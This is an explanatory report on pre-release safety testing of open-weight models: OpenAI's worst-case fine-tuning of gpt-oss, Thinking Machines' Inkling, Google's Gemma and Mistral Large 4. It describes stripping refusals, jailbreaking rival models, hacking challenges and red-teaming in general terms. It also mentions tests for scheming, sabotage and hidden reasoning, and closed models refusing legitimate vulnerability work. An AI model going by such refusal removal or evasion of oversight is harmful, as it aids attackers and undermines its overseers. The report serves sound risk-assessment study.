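They then trained one version for biology. The model practised answering questions with a web browser, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. The training material included public sets of biology questions, in-house data made with specialists, and laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had planted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. The researchers added these protocols because the model trailed human experts most at debugging. They noted that a novice probably couldn't assemble some of this material.

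OpenAI trained a separate version of gpt-oss for hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Most were at high-school or college level, and the model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites containing solutions and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

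### Results in biology

The released model's refusals hid a lot of ability. On a test of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, it scored 0% because it refused to answer. With its refusals removed and no other change, it scored 62.5%, about three times the human expert baseline of 20%.

The table gives the main scores in per cent. OpenAI tested o3, its closed model released in April 2025, with a browser and without its refusals. It tested the three rival open models without a browser or extra training, but used jailbreaks to get round their refusals.

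| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
| Long-form questions on biological weapons | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
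| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

The fine-tuned model was roughly level with o3 on the first two tests and clearly behind on the two that involve debugging an experiment. (In their text, Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead of o3 on practical knowledge, but the scores in their chart put it about a point behind, and the model card also ranks o3 first.)

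Most of the gain came from the cheap steps, removing refusals and adding browsing. On the practical knowledge test, the model scored 67.0 without refusals, 75.4 once it could browse, and 75.7 after the extra biology training. Across the four tests, that training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. This suggests that a well-funded attacker would not have gained much more by training for longer on similar material. It also means an attacker with little money could get most of the way to OpenAI's worst case.

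Among the open models, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored highest on every test except the long-form questions, where the differences were within the margin of error. But OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. Fine-tuning the others would presumably have raised their scores too, so the results probably overstate gpt-oss's lead.

The TroubleshootingBench result is harder to explain away, because gpt-oss beat the other open models even before fine-tuning. OpenAI built this test for the study. Scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had used in their own laboratories, changing any that came from publications, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. The researchers judged the seven-point lead statistically significant, but it is small, equal to about four of the test's 52 questions.

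SecureBio's automated tests produced similar results, with the fine-tuned model performing on average about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. To represent R1-0528 with browsing, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product it believed was built on DeepSeek's R1. In manual red-teaming and longer biological design tasks, SecureBio generally rated fine-tuned gpt-oss above DeepSeek's model but below o3 in reliability and depth.

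OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, but the halving seems to have provided little protection. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on those datasets in full. With refusals removed from both models, they did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues took this as a hint that attackers could not gain much quickly by restoring the halved datasets, though they did not test this. They acknowledged elsewhere that restoring the filtered documents might help attackers.

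### Results in hacking

Training for hacking had even less effect. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model's small improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored three points below o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model, including o3, got through any of them unaided.

The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help. Browsing did not help much either. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security.

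The researchers also asked whether an attacker could succeed by letting the model try again and again. They fitted a curve of this form to their results:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

p is the chance that a single try succeeds, and α adjusts for similarity between tries. If α is 1, every try is independent. If α is 0.5, 100 tries are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but probably not when trying to break into a live system unnoticed, because hundreds of failures would attract attention.

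### OpenAI's two questions

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. OpenAI first tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training system.

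On 17 July, during the delay, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that it treated as High capability in biology. OpenAI could put external guardrails around that product, but such guardrails would not have come with the gpt-oss weights.

OpenAI then asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues phrased this more cautiously, writing that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. (Whether a comparison with released models is a good enough reason to publish is a wider dispute, and the researchers themselves advised looking at absolute risk too.)

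The clearest effect of delaying the planned mid-July launch was to strengthen OpenAI's case that gpt-oss did not advance the frontier. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared, and in follow-up tests OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. The case improved because rivals had released stronger models, and gpt-oss had not become any safer.

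OpenAI may also have used the time to act on its reviewers' advice. The delay produced more evidence about the model, but neither the card nor the paper mentions any dangerous finding from the extra tests or any change to the weights because of them. The evidence was still worth having, because OpenAI could have stopped the release if a test in July had gone badly.

### What the reviewers asked for

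OpenAI invited three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. The fine-tuning results in that draft were for o4-mini, so the reviewers could influence the later experiments on gpt-oss.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted, while METR counted eight, with one more partly addressed.

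Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols, built TroubleshootingBench, and updated an old virology test. It separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, and specified who its human experts were. METR had also asked for more checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of that test overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

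OpenAI listed three urgent recommendations that it had turned down:

- *Apply stronger software to every test.* In the suggested method, the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. OpenAI had tried this in places and expected little from repeating everything.
- *Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High*, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its others did not.
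- *Measure how well an open and a closed model work together.* An attacker could put most questions to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for those the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the experiment would reveal little.

That last reply is probably correct about the experiment, but the tests have a gap. An open model may help an attacker most with requests that closed models reject, and a test made mostly of harmless questions can't measure that help.

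The dispute over ProtocolQA matters more because it concerns the threshold for High. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. If a model must match experts on ProtocolQA to count as High, keeping the test makes High harder to reach. o3 later fell short on a second test, TroubleshootingBench, but only by about four points, or two questions out of 52. Fine-tuned gpt-oss fell further short, scoring 28.2% on ProtocolQA against an expert threshold of 54%.

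METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that the decision was "a holistic process" involving test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Setting thresholds in advance stops a company from changing them after it sees the results. But OpenAI did not show METR the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them, so nobody outside the company can check that they stayed the same.

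METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared in October, more than two months after the release. METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions. It reviewed only the method and gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should have released the weights.

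### What the tests could have missed

Wallace and colleagues admitted that they might have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also simple. Other researchers had already raised hacking scores with software that tracks progress and divides a job among several agents. Such software might well fix the poor use of time and the stopping too early that caused many of gpt-oss's failures. The hacking result was therefore more likely than the biology result to go out of date, although the model would have to improve a lot, since it couldn't complete a single simulated network.

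The worst-case study covered two of the three areas that OpenAI's framework tracks. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for the third, AI research, because it judged the model to be far from the High capability level there. The framework groups chemical and biological weapons in one category, but every benchmark OpenAI listed for that category tests biology.

OpenAI's study also had no human participants. It measured only the model's answers, even though OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices. Meta had tested Llama 3.1 with human participants, but it had not trained that model for harm. Nobody has published a study of novices working with a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, which would be the most direct test of OpenAI's threshold but difficult to run safely.

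Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, challenged OpenAI's conclusion soon after the release. In a post on gpt-oss's biology results, he put the chance that the model met the High threshold at about 25%, and that o3 did at about 35%. He accepted that the tests were fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but he did not think they ruled out High. He described OpenAI's effort to draw out the model's abilities as low to moderate.

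If Greenblatt is right about o3, OpenAI's results are much less reassuring, because OpenAI relied heavily on the finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, a model already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues did not reassess that judgement. The debugging test scores support OpenAI's case independently of o3, but only to the extent that those tests measure what holds novices back.

Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release. He guessed that it would cause about 2,000 bioterrorism deaths in expectation, meaning a small chance of a very large number of deaths, but would save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety researchers. He did not publish a calculation for the 2,000 figure.

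One person who replied to him thought the model posed almost no risk, because it did well on benchmarks but poorly on less familiar tests and often made things up. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, argued that no existing benchmark could settle the matter, because growing a virus takes manual skills, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample, that are very hard to write down and test in a quiz. This objection applies equally to confident claims that the model is dangerous or safe.

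### Since the release

Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly, because OpenAI did not release the dangerous versions of gpt-oss and described their training only in general terms, to avoid showing attackers how to make them. Other groups can try the approach on the public weights, but a weaker result might only mean that they had less money or worse tools. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, passed academic review and appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems for the safety of open models, some of them in evaluation, and calls for developers to be open about their methods as well as their weights.

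In October 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it had further trained from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. This release was a weak test of whether OpenAI would keep up the practice, because anyone who wanted to build a dangerous biology model could already start from the original gpt-oss, so the new weights added little to the worst-case risk. A stronger general-purpose model would need the whole process again.

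It might also produce a different result. In August 2025, OpenAI's best models could not complete a simple simulated network attack without help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is a hosted model, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards.

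Most such safeguards would not come with downloaded weights. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2025, when they wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They suggested that developers look for ways to stop people from retraining a model for particular tasks, and that governments and companies invest in making society more resilient to biological and cyber attacks.

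## What did Thinking Machines do before releasing Inkling in 2026?

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab took up OpenAI's idea of worst-case fine-tuning for its own first model, Inkling. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had founded the start-up more than a year earlier, as Ghaffary reported in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026). Inkling came out on 15 July. It has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them at each step, and accepts text, images and sound. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters and 12 billion in use at each step, followed on 30 July. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the models and build products on them.

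Thinking Machines focused on customization rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models on the company's servers. A model that is easy to retrain suits that business, but attackers can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

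Thinking Machines Lab's launch post, *Inkling*, described the model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company reported that Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, compared with 82.7% for the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2. This comparison matters because the safety case relies mainly on the claim that Inkling added little to what people could already download.

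### Tests inside the company

The fullest account of the testing is Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which appeared on 31 July, the day after Inkling-Small. The company's own tests had three tracks:

- *Dangerous dual-use subjects*, meaning CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and offensive hacking. The testers checked what the models knew and whether they could put the knowledge to use in realistic settings.
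- *Broad misuse*, which covered direct requests for harmful content and the models' behaviour when they worked as agents with tools.
- *Harmful prompts in many forms*, across 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The testers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looked similar.

The pairing exposes a model that gets a good safety score by refusing anything that mentions poison. Testing many languages also made sense, because Meta had found two years earlier that mixing languages led Llama 3.1 to give more harmful answers.

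Thinking Machines Lab found Inkling and Inkling-Small "in line with other open-weight models" in every track. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) contains no scores for weapons knowledge or hacking, so readers cannot check how close the results were or tell which other models the company meant.

### Four outside testers

The company also gave four organisations early access to Inkling:

| Tester | What it looked for |
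|---|---|
| Scale AI | Ways to make the model break the company's rules on general misuse |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users: suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in CBRN and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model recognises tests |

This testing covered more ground than OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which dealt only with biology and hacking, but Thinking Machines Lab reported the findings only in aggregate. The model card describes Inkling as "materially below frontier capabilities" on loss of control, the area Apollo covered. It also reports that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests when users phrased them indirectly or as role-play. The card does not attribute that finding to a specific tester, and it includes no separate result from FAR.AI, whose work is the most relevant to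 catastrophic misuse.

For the role-play problem, the company recommended that developers add filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, which helps only where the developer is well-meaning.

The card also leaves out how long each organisation had to test the model and which version it tested. Thinking Machines Lab noted in its launch post that it ran its forecasting benchmarks between 30 June and 13 July on a different version of Inkling from the one it released. If the safety testers also had an earlier version, their findings probably still apply, but the company would need to show that later training had not changed the model much.

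### The fine-tuning study

Thinking Machines Lab also trained versions of its models to stop refusing, and used them to estimate what an attacker could get from the models without safeguards. OpenAI had started the same way with gpt-oss but then trained separate versions on biology and hacking. The Inkling card mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" but no extra training in dangerous subjects.

Leaving out that training may have made little difference in biology, since most of gpt-oss's gain there came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. Testing a version of Inkling with no refusals and a good browser might therefore have given results fairly close to those of OpenAI's fuller method. But the card does not mention a browser and gives no scores for these versions. OpenAI published enough numbers for outsiders to dispute its conclusion, but for Inkling they have only the conclusion.

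### The numbers it did publish

All the safety scores in the model card measure refusals. Nearly every recent model refuses almost all of the plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT. FORTRESS covers weapons and violence and includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so its scores differ more between models. The table gives scores in per cent from the Inkling card and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Higher is better in every column.

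| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless look-alikes | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 99.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 99.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0 | 55.1 | 98.7 |

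At launch, the company wrote that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it had compared on FORTRESS. Inkling's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra on harmful requests was 0.4 points. The launch comparison also left out MiniMax M2.7, which beat Inkling by more than eight points in the card that the company published two weeks later. (MiniMax's model did worse on the harmless questions, so neither is simply better.)

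These scores are respectable and matter to the many people who will use Inkling unmodified but, like all refusal rates, they are weak evidence about what attackers could do with it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called the card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs".

### Why Inkling-Small came later

On 15 July the company previewed Inkling-Small but withheld its weights, saying it was still finishing the tests. It published the weights 15 days later. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the company also trained the preview version on coding tasks for two more weeks during the delay.

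The extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 52.7% to 64.7% and lowered its FORTRESS score on harmful requests from 75.6% to 71.6%. The released model was therefore better at working on a computer than the preview, and somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. Neither change is alarming. The extra training may well have begun before the preview, but if it began that day, it ended about a day before the release, which would have left almost no time to test the finished weights. The card reports dangerous-capability testing "ahead of release" without dates.

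### Is the model safe, and is the world ready?

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out a two-part rule for publishing weights. First, the developer must ask whether the model is safe, by finding out what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes the guardrails. Second, the developer must ask whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning the organisations and tools that would have to withstand the model's misuse. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once most companies have used a similar model to fix their own software.

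A model that is too dangerous to publish today could therefore become safe enough later, without any change to its weights, if defences improve. But defenders learn by working with capable models, and Thinking Machines Lab acknowledged that every expansion of access also lets in more people who could misuse them.

For Inkling, Thinking Machines focused mainly on the model itself. Its release decisions "primarily addressed" whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company called a finding of no advance over those models "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, ease of customization or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

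Those questions were worth asking about these two models. Open models that beat Inkling on image tests already existed, but Inkling scored 56.6% on the Audio MC benchmark, while the two open models in the launch comparison scored about 24%. Accessibility is more relevant to Inkling-Small. It came within a point of the larger Inkling on a general index of ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), and a compressed version runs on a single data-centre chip, while Inkling needs at least four. The cards state the overall conclusion that neither model presented a risk of material uplift, but give no separate findings on audio or hardware.

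Thinking Machines did not report measuring whether the world was ready for Inkling, and it listed how to measure readiness among its unanswered questions.

Thinking Machines also hopes to make models that lack dangerous knowledge, for instance by filtering it out of the training data. The company described this as an open research problem, because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed, and because dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary technical knowledge. The Inkling card mentions safety only as one possible purpose of data filtering.

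### Staged access

Under the company's plan for staged release, a model could start on a hosted service for a small group, then open to the general public with monitoring, and perhaps end with downloadable weights. During these stages, vetted defenders could use the model to find and patch weaknesses, and vetted researchers could study its internals.

Hosted fine-tuning, which Tinker provides, would be the last stage before open weights. Customers can retrain the model, but the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can cut off access. The company conceded that this allows more misuse than a service that only answers questions. The plan suits the company's commercial interests because it sells hosted fine-tuning, but the argument for an intermediate stage holds regardless of who makes it.

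The company wrote that the stages need not end in open weights and that each step should depend on evidence, but it did not specify what evidence. It called the plan "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and promised a more detailed one, including conditions for stopping.

Inkling did not go through these stages. Its weights were available for download the day it appeared on Tinker, 16 days before the policy came out. Thinking Machines Lab soon kept one promise from the policy, offering grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models in its *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

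Thinking Machines Lab began staging its releases in November, with a stronger model than Inkling. On 5 November, its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model that customers could use and fine-tune on Tinker. They could not download the model or their own fine-tuned versions until the weights came out. The company cited its July policy and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming. Two days after the announcement, the weights were not yet on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as PyTorchKR noted in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026).

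The one-week period counts as staged access, though it is short. It gives the company time to notice obvious abuse but gives defenders little time to build protections. The outside tests were not yet complete when the company named the week, which suggests that it expected to pass them.

Thinking Machines Lab did not stage its next release. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announced a 26-billion-parameter model on 20 November, with the weights available immediately. The model runs its middle layers three times for each piece of text, which lets it do more reasoning without writing it down. The company studied whether this would make the model harder to monitor. In a research version, running these layers three times instead of once raised the length of task the model could manage without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. The reasoning it wrote stayed legible, and sabotage did not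 tend to increase. The July policy sets no size below which a developer can skip the stages, though a small model probably needs less caution than a large one.

### How much the release proves

Thinking Machines Lab did not yet exist when companies made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, and no American law required it to hire outside testers for Inkling. It hired them for this first model anyway, which makes it hard for much larger developers to argue that outside testing is impractical.

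Europe complicates the picture. The company published a *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) that names a European representative and gives 15 July as the date Inkling entered the EU market, so it was already following some EU rules. The EU's AI Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. A standard rule of thumb is six calculations per active parameter for each token, or piece of data, in training. Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives:

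6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

That rough estimate is slightly above the threshold, so the testing may not have been entirely voluntary, although the company chose these four testers itself.

The company also chose what was tested, decided what counted as a "material" increase in risk, and judged the results itself. Its judgement was probably right, because stronger open models were already available. But a careless company would probably have released Inkling for the same reason, so the release is little evidence of what Thinking Machines Lab would do if a test went badly.

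In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the model 31 points on a newer version of its index, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. Thinking Machines could still compare it with Chinese models, but had far fewer higher-scoring models to cite.

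## What did Google, Mistral and xAI publish about testing their open models?

Google, Mistral and xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so unlike Thinking Machines, they had promised to assess severe risks before deploying a frontier model. Google and Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. But the three companies published very different amounts about the open models they then released.

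### Google's Gemma models

Gemma is a family of fairly small open-weight models that Google builds alongside Gemini, its closed family. In the technical report on the second generation, *Gemma 2* (2024), Google wrote only that the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was low. To test hacking, Google gave the 27-billion-parameter model automated capture-the-flag challenges. On the easier set, the model did significantly better than an older Gemma coding model with 7 billion parameters, but it was much weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro. For security reasons, the testers left out challenges that needed internet access.

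Google tested for CBRN knowledge again in 2025 because the Gemma 3 models were better at science and mathematics than earlier generations. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice tests that used an internal set of questions for biological, radiological and nuclear risks and another research group's method for chemical hazards. As before, Google found that the models' knowledge was low and gave no score. Multiple-choice questions are a reasonable first check, because a model that lacks the basic facts is unlikely to help much with harder work. But a model that does well on them needs further tests, and without a score nobody outside Google can tell how close Gemma 3 came to needing them.

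Google announced Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (*Gemma 4*, 2026) and added a 12-billion-parameter version on 3 June (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026). The Gemma Team published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) in July, three months after the first weights came out.

Gemma 4 was much more capable than Gemma 3. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, only slightly more than the largest Gemma 3, but it scored 84.3% on the GPQA Diamond science exam, compared with 42.4% for its predecessor. It scored 36% on a hard set of command-line tasks, up from 4%. Human raters on the Arena website liked its answers about as much as those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has roughly 50 times as many parameters.

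The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* contains less about dangerous capabilities than the earlier reports did. It gives no results for CBRN or hacking, names no outside tester and describes no version retrained for harm. Google wrote that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and that the models rarely broke its content policies, which cover child abuse, dangerous instructions, hate speech and harassment.

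Google ran its tests without safety filters but with the safety training still in place. An attacker may not need to remove that training, because Google also publishes "pre-trained" versions of the models, according to the page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, and these have not gone through safety training.

Google publishes much more about its closed models than its open ones. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about successive steps towards a CBRN weapon. They found the answers accurate and detailed enough that the model could lower some barriers for attackers with few resources. Google concluded, however, that the model had not reached the critical level. The model did reach an early-warning threshold for hacking, and Google promised to test more often and speed up its safeguards. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a separate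 report on severe risks. If Gemma 4 really went through the same evaluations, Google has similar findings for it and could publish them.

### Testing in proportion to risk

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google promised "assessments and safety mitigations proportionate to the potential risks" and said it would share models only when confident that the benefits significantly outweighed the foreseeable risks. In the corresponding sentence of the Gemma 4 report, Google promises proportionate mitigations but omits the word "assessments", which may be only a stylistic change.

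There is a good case for testing weaker models less thoroughly. Thorough expert testing takes weeks, and Google releases Gemma in many sizes and specialised versions. Tests of a larger model can also indicate the most that smaller ones could do. If Gemini cannot help a novice make a weapon even with its filters and refusals removed, a much weaker Google model almost certainly can't either, and the testers can spend their time elsewhere.

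The larger model's results are useful as a ceiling only while that model is comfortably below the danger level. Once Gemini 2.5 had triggered the warning for hacking ability, Google could no longer rely on Gemini's results to show that every later Gemma model was safe. It would have needed either to test the new model directly or to show that it was far weaker than Gemini 2.5.

Size is also a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. Google says the smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches the largest Gemma 3 with a tenth of the parameters. Google seems to have understood this in 2025, when it tested Gemma 3 for weapons knowledge because the model's science scores had improved. By the same reasoning, Gemma 4 needed more testing than Gemma 3 because it scored twice as high on a science exam. Google may well have done that testing, but it published less about it than about Gemma 3's.

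Tests of a general model also reveal little about the biological skills that specialised training could add later. In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). Predicting drug responses is useful medical research and a long way from making a weapon, but CellGemma shows how a developer can add biological skills to Gemma after release.

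### Does Google's safety framework cover Gemma?

Google wrote in the Gemma 4 report that its testing upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, which suggests that the framework applies to Gemma in some way. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April, about two weeks after the first Gemma 4 weights came out. It addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models", so its requirements for Gemma depend on whether Google counts a 31-billion-parameter model as frontier. Google could reasonably say it isn't, since Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on Arena in June.

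Google's framework would suit open-weight models well, because Google looks for capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". But in the Gemma 4 report, Google does not state which levels it checked or how far below them the model fell.

### Mistral before Large 4

Mistral, a French company, released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, the day after Llama 3.1 405B came out. The model had 123 billion parameters, and its licence allowed only research and non-commercial use, as Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2*.

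The clearest published safety result for Mistral Large came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. It rated the November 2024 version "Very Good" overall on a French-language test that covered hazards including weapons of mass destruction. The rating was for the model combined with a filter on its answers, as MLCommons' title, *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, indicates. It is unclear whether Mistral tested the model for dangerous capabilities without the filter.

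Mistral Large 3 followed on 2 December 2025, with 675 billion parameters and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In its launch post, Mistral reported that the model ranked second among open models that do not reason before answering. Public information about safety tests is thin. NVIDIA's *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA, lists the testing data as undisclosed. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no research paper and described the model card as mainly about how to run the model. (The index's link leads to another company's card, so that last judgement may be a mistake.)

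In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter filter that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe. It has the same limits as Meta's Llama Guard.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral did considerably more before it published Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model. It opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 but held back the weights. Mistral's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* (2026) said cybersecurity companies, "vetted partners" and state authorities would red-team the model in the meantime. Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026) reported that testing would take roughly three weeks, with the weights due on 27 October. They were released by 29 October.

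The testers used a version of Mistral's model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was a good choice, because an attacker with the weights would try to make something similar. The test falls between evaluating a model without guardrails and fine-tuning it for the worst case. Mistral's post doesn't include how the company expanded the model's abilities or how much it spent, so it is unclear how close the test came to the worst case. The red-teaming it describes also focused on hacking, while OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss for both hacking and biology.

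Hacking was the obvious area to focus on, since Mistral was marketing the model partly on its hacking skill. At the preview, Large 4 solved 93% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions. It also scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it, the highest score of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

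Mistral presented this willingness as an advantage. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, described a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Security teams often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a closed model that refuses halfway through an emergency is a serious problem for them. But an attacker also needs to reproduce a flaw before exploiting it. The two requests look much the same, and the model can't check who is asking.

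Mistral's answer was that the model can tell defensive work from malicious work. In *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* (2026), the company published the average share of malicious cyber requests that each model refused, using prompts from three public test sets:

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview version | 95% |
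| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

These are good results for ordinary use, and they include a figure for Gemma 4 that is missing from Google's own report. But they measure only refusals, and OpenAI had trained almost all refusals out of gpt-oss. The test prompts are also openly malicious, and a sensible attacker would instead claim to be defending a network.

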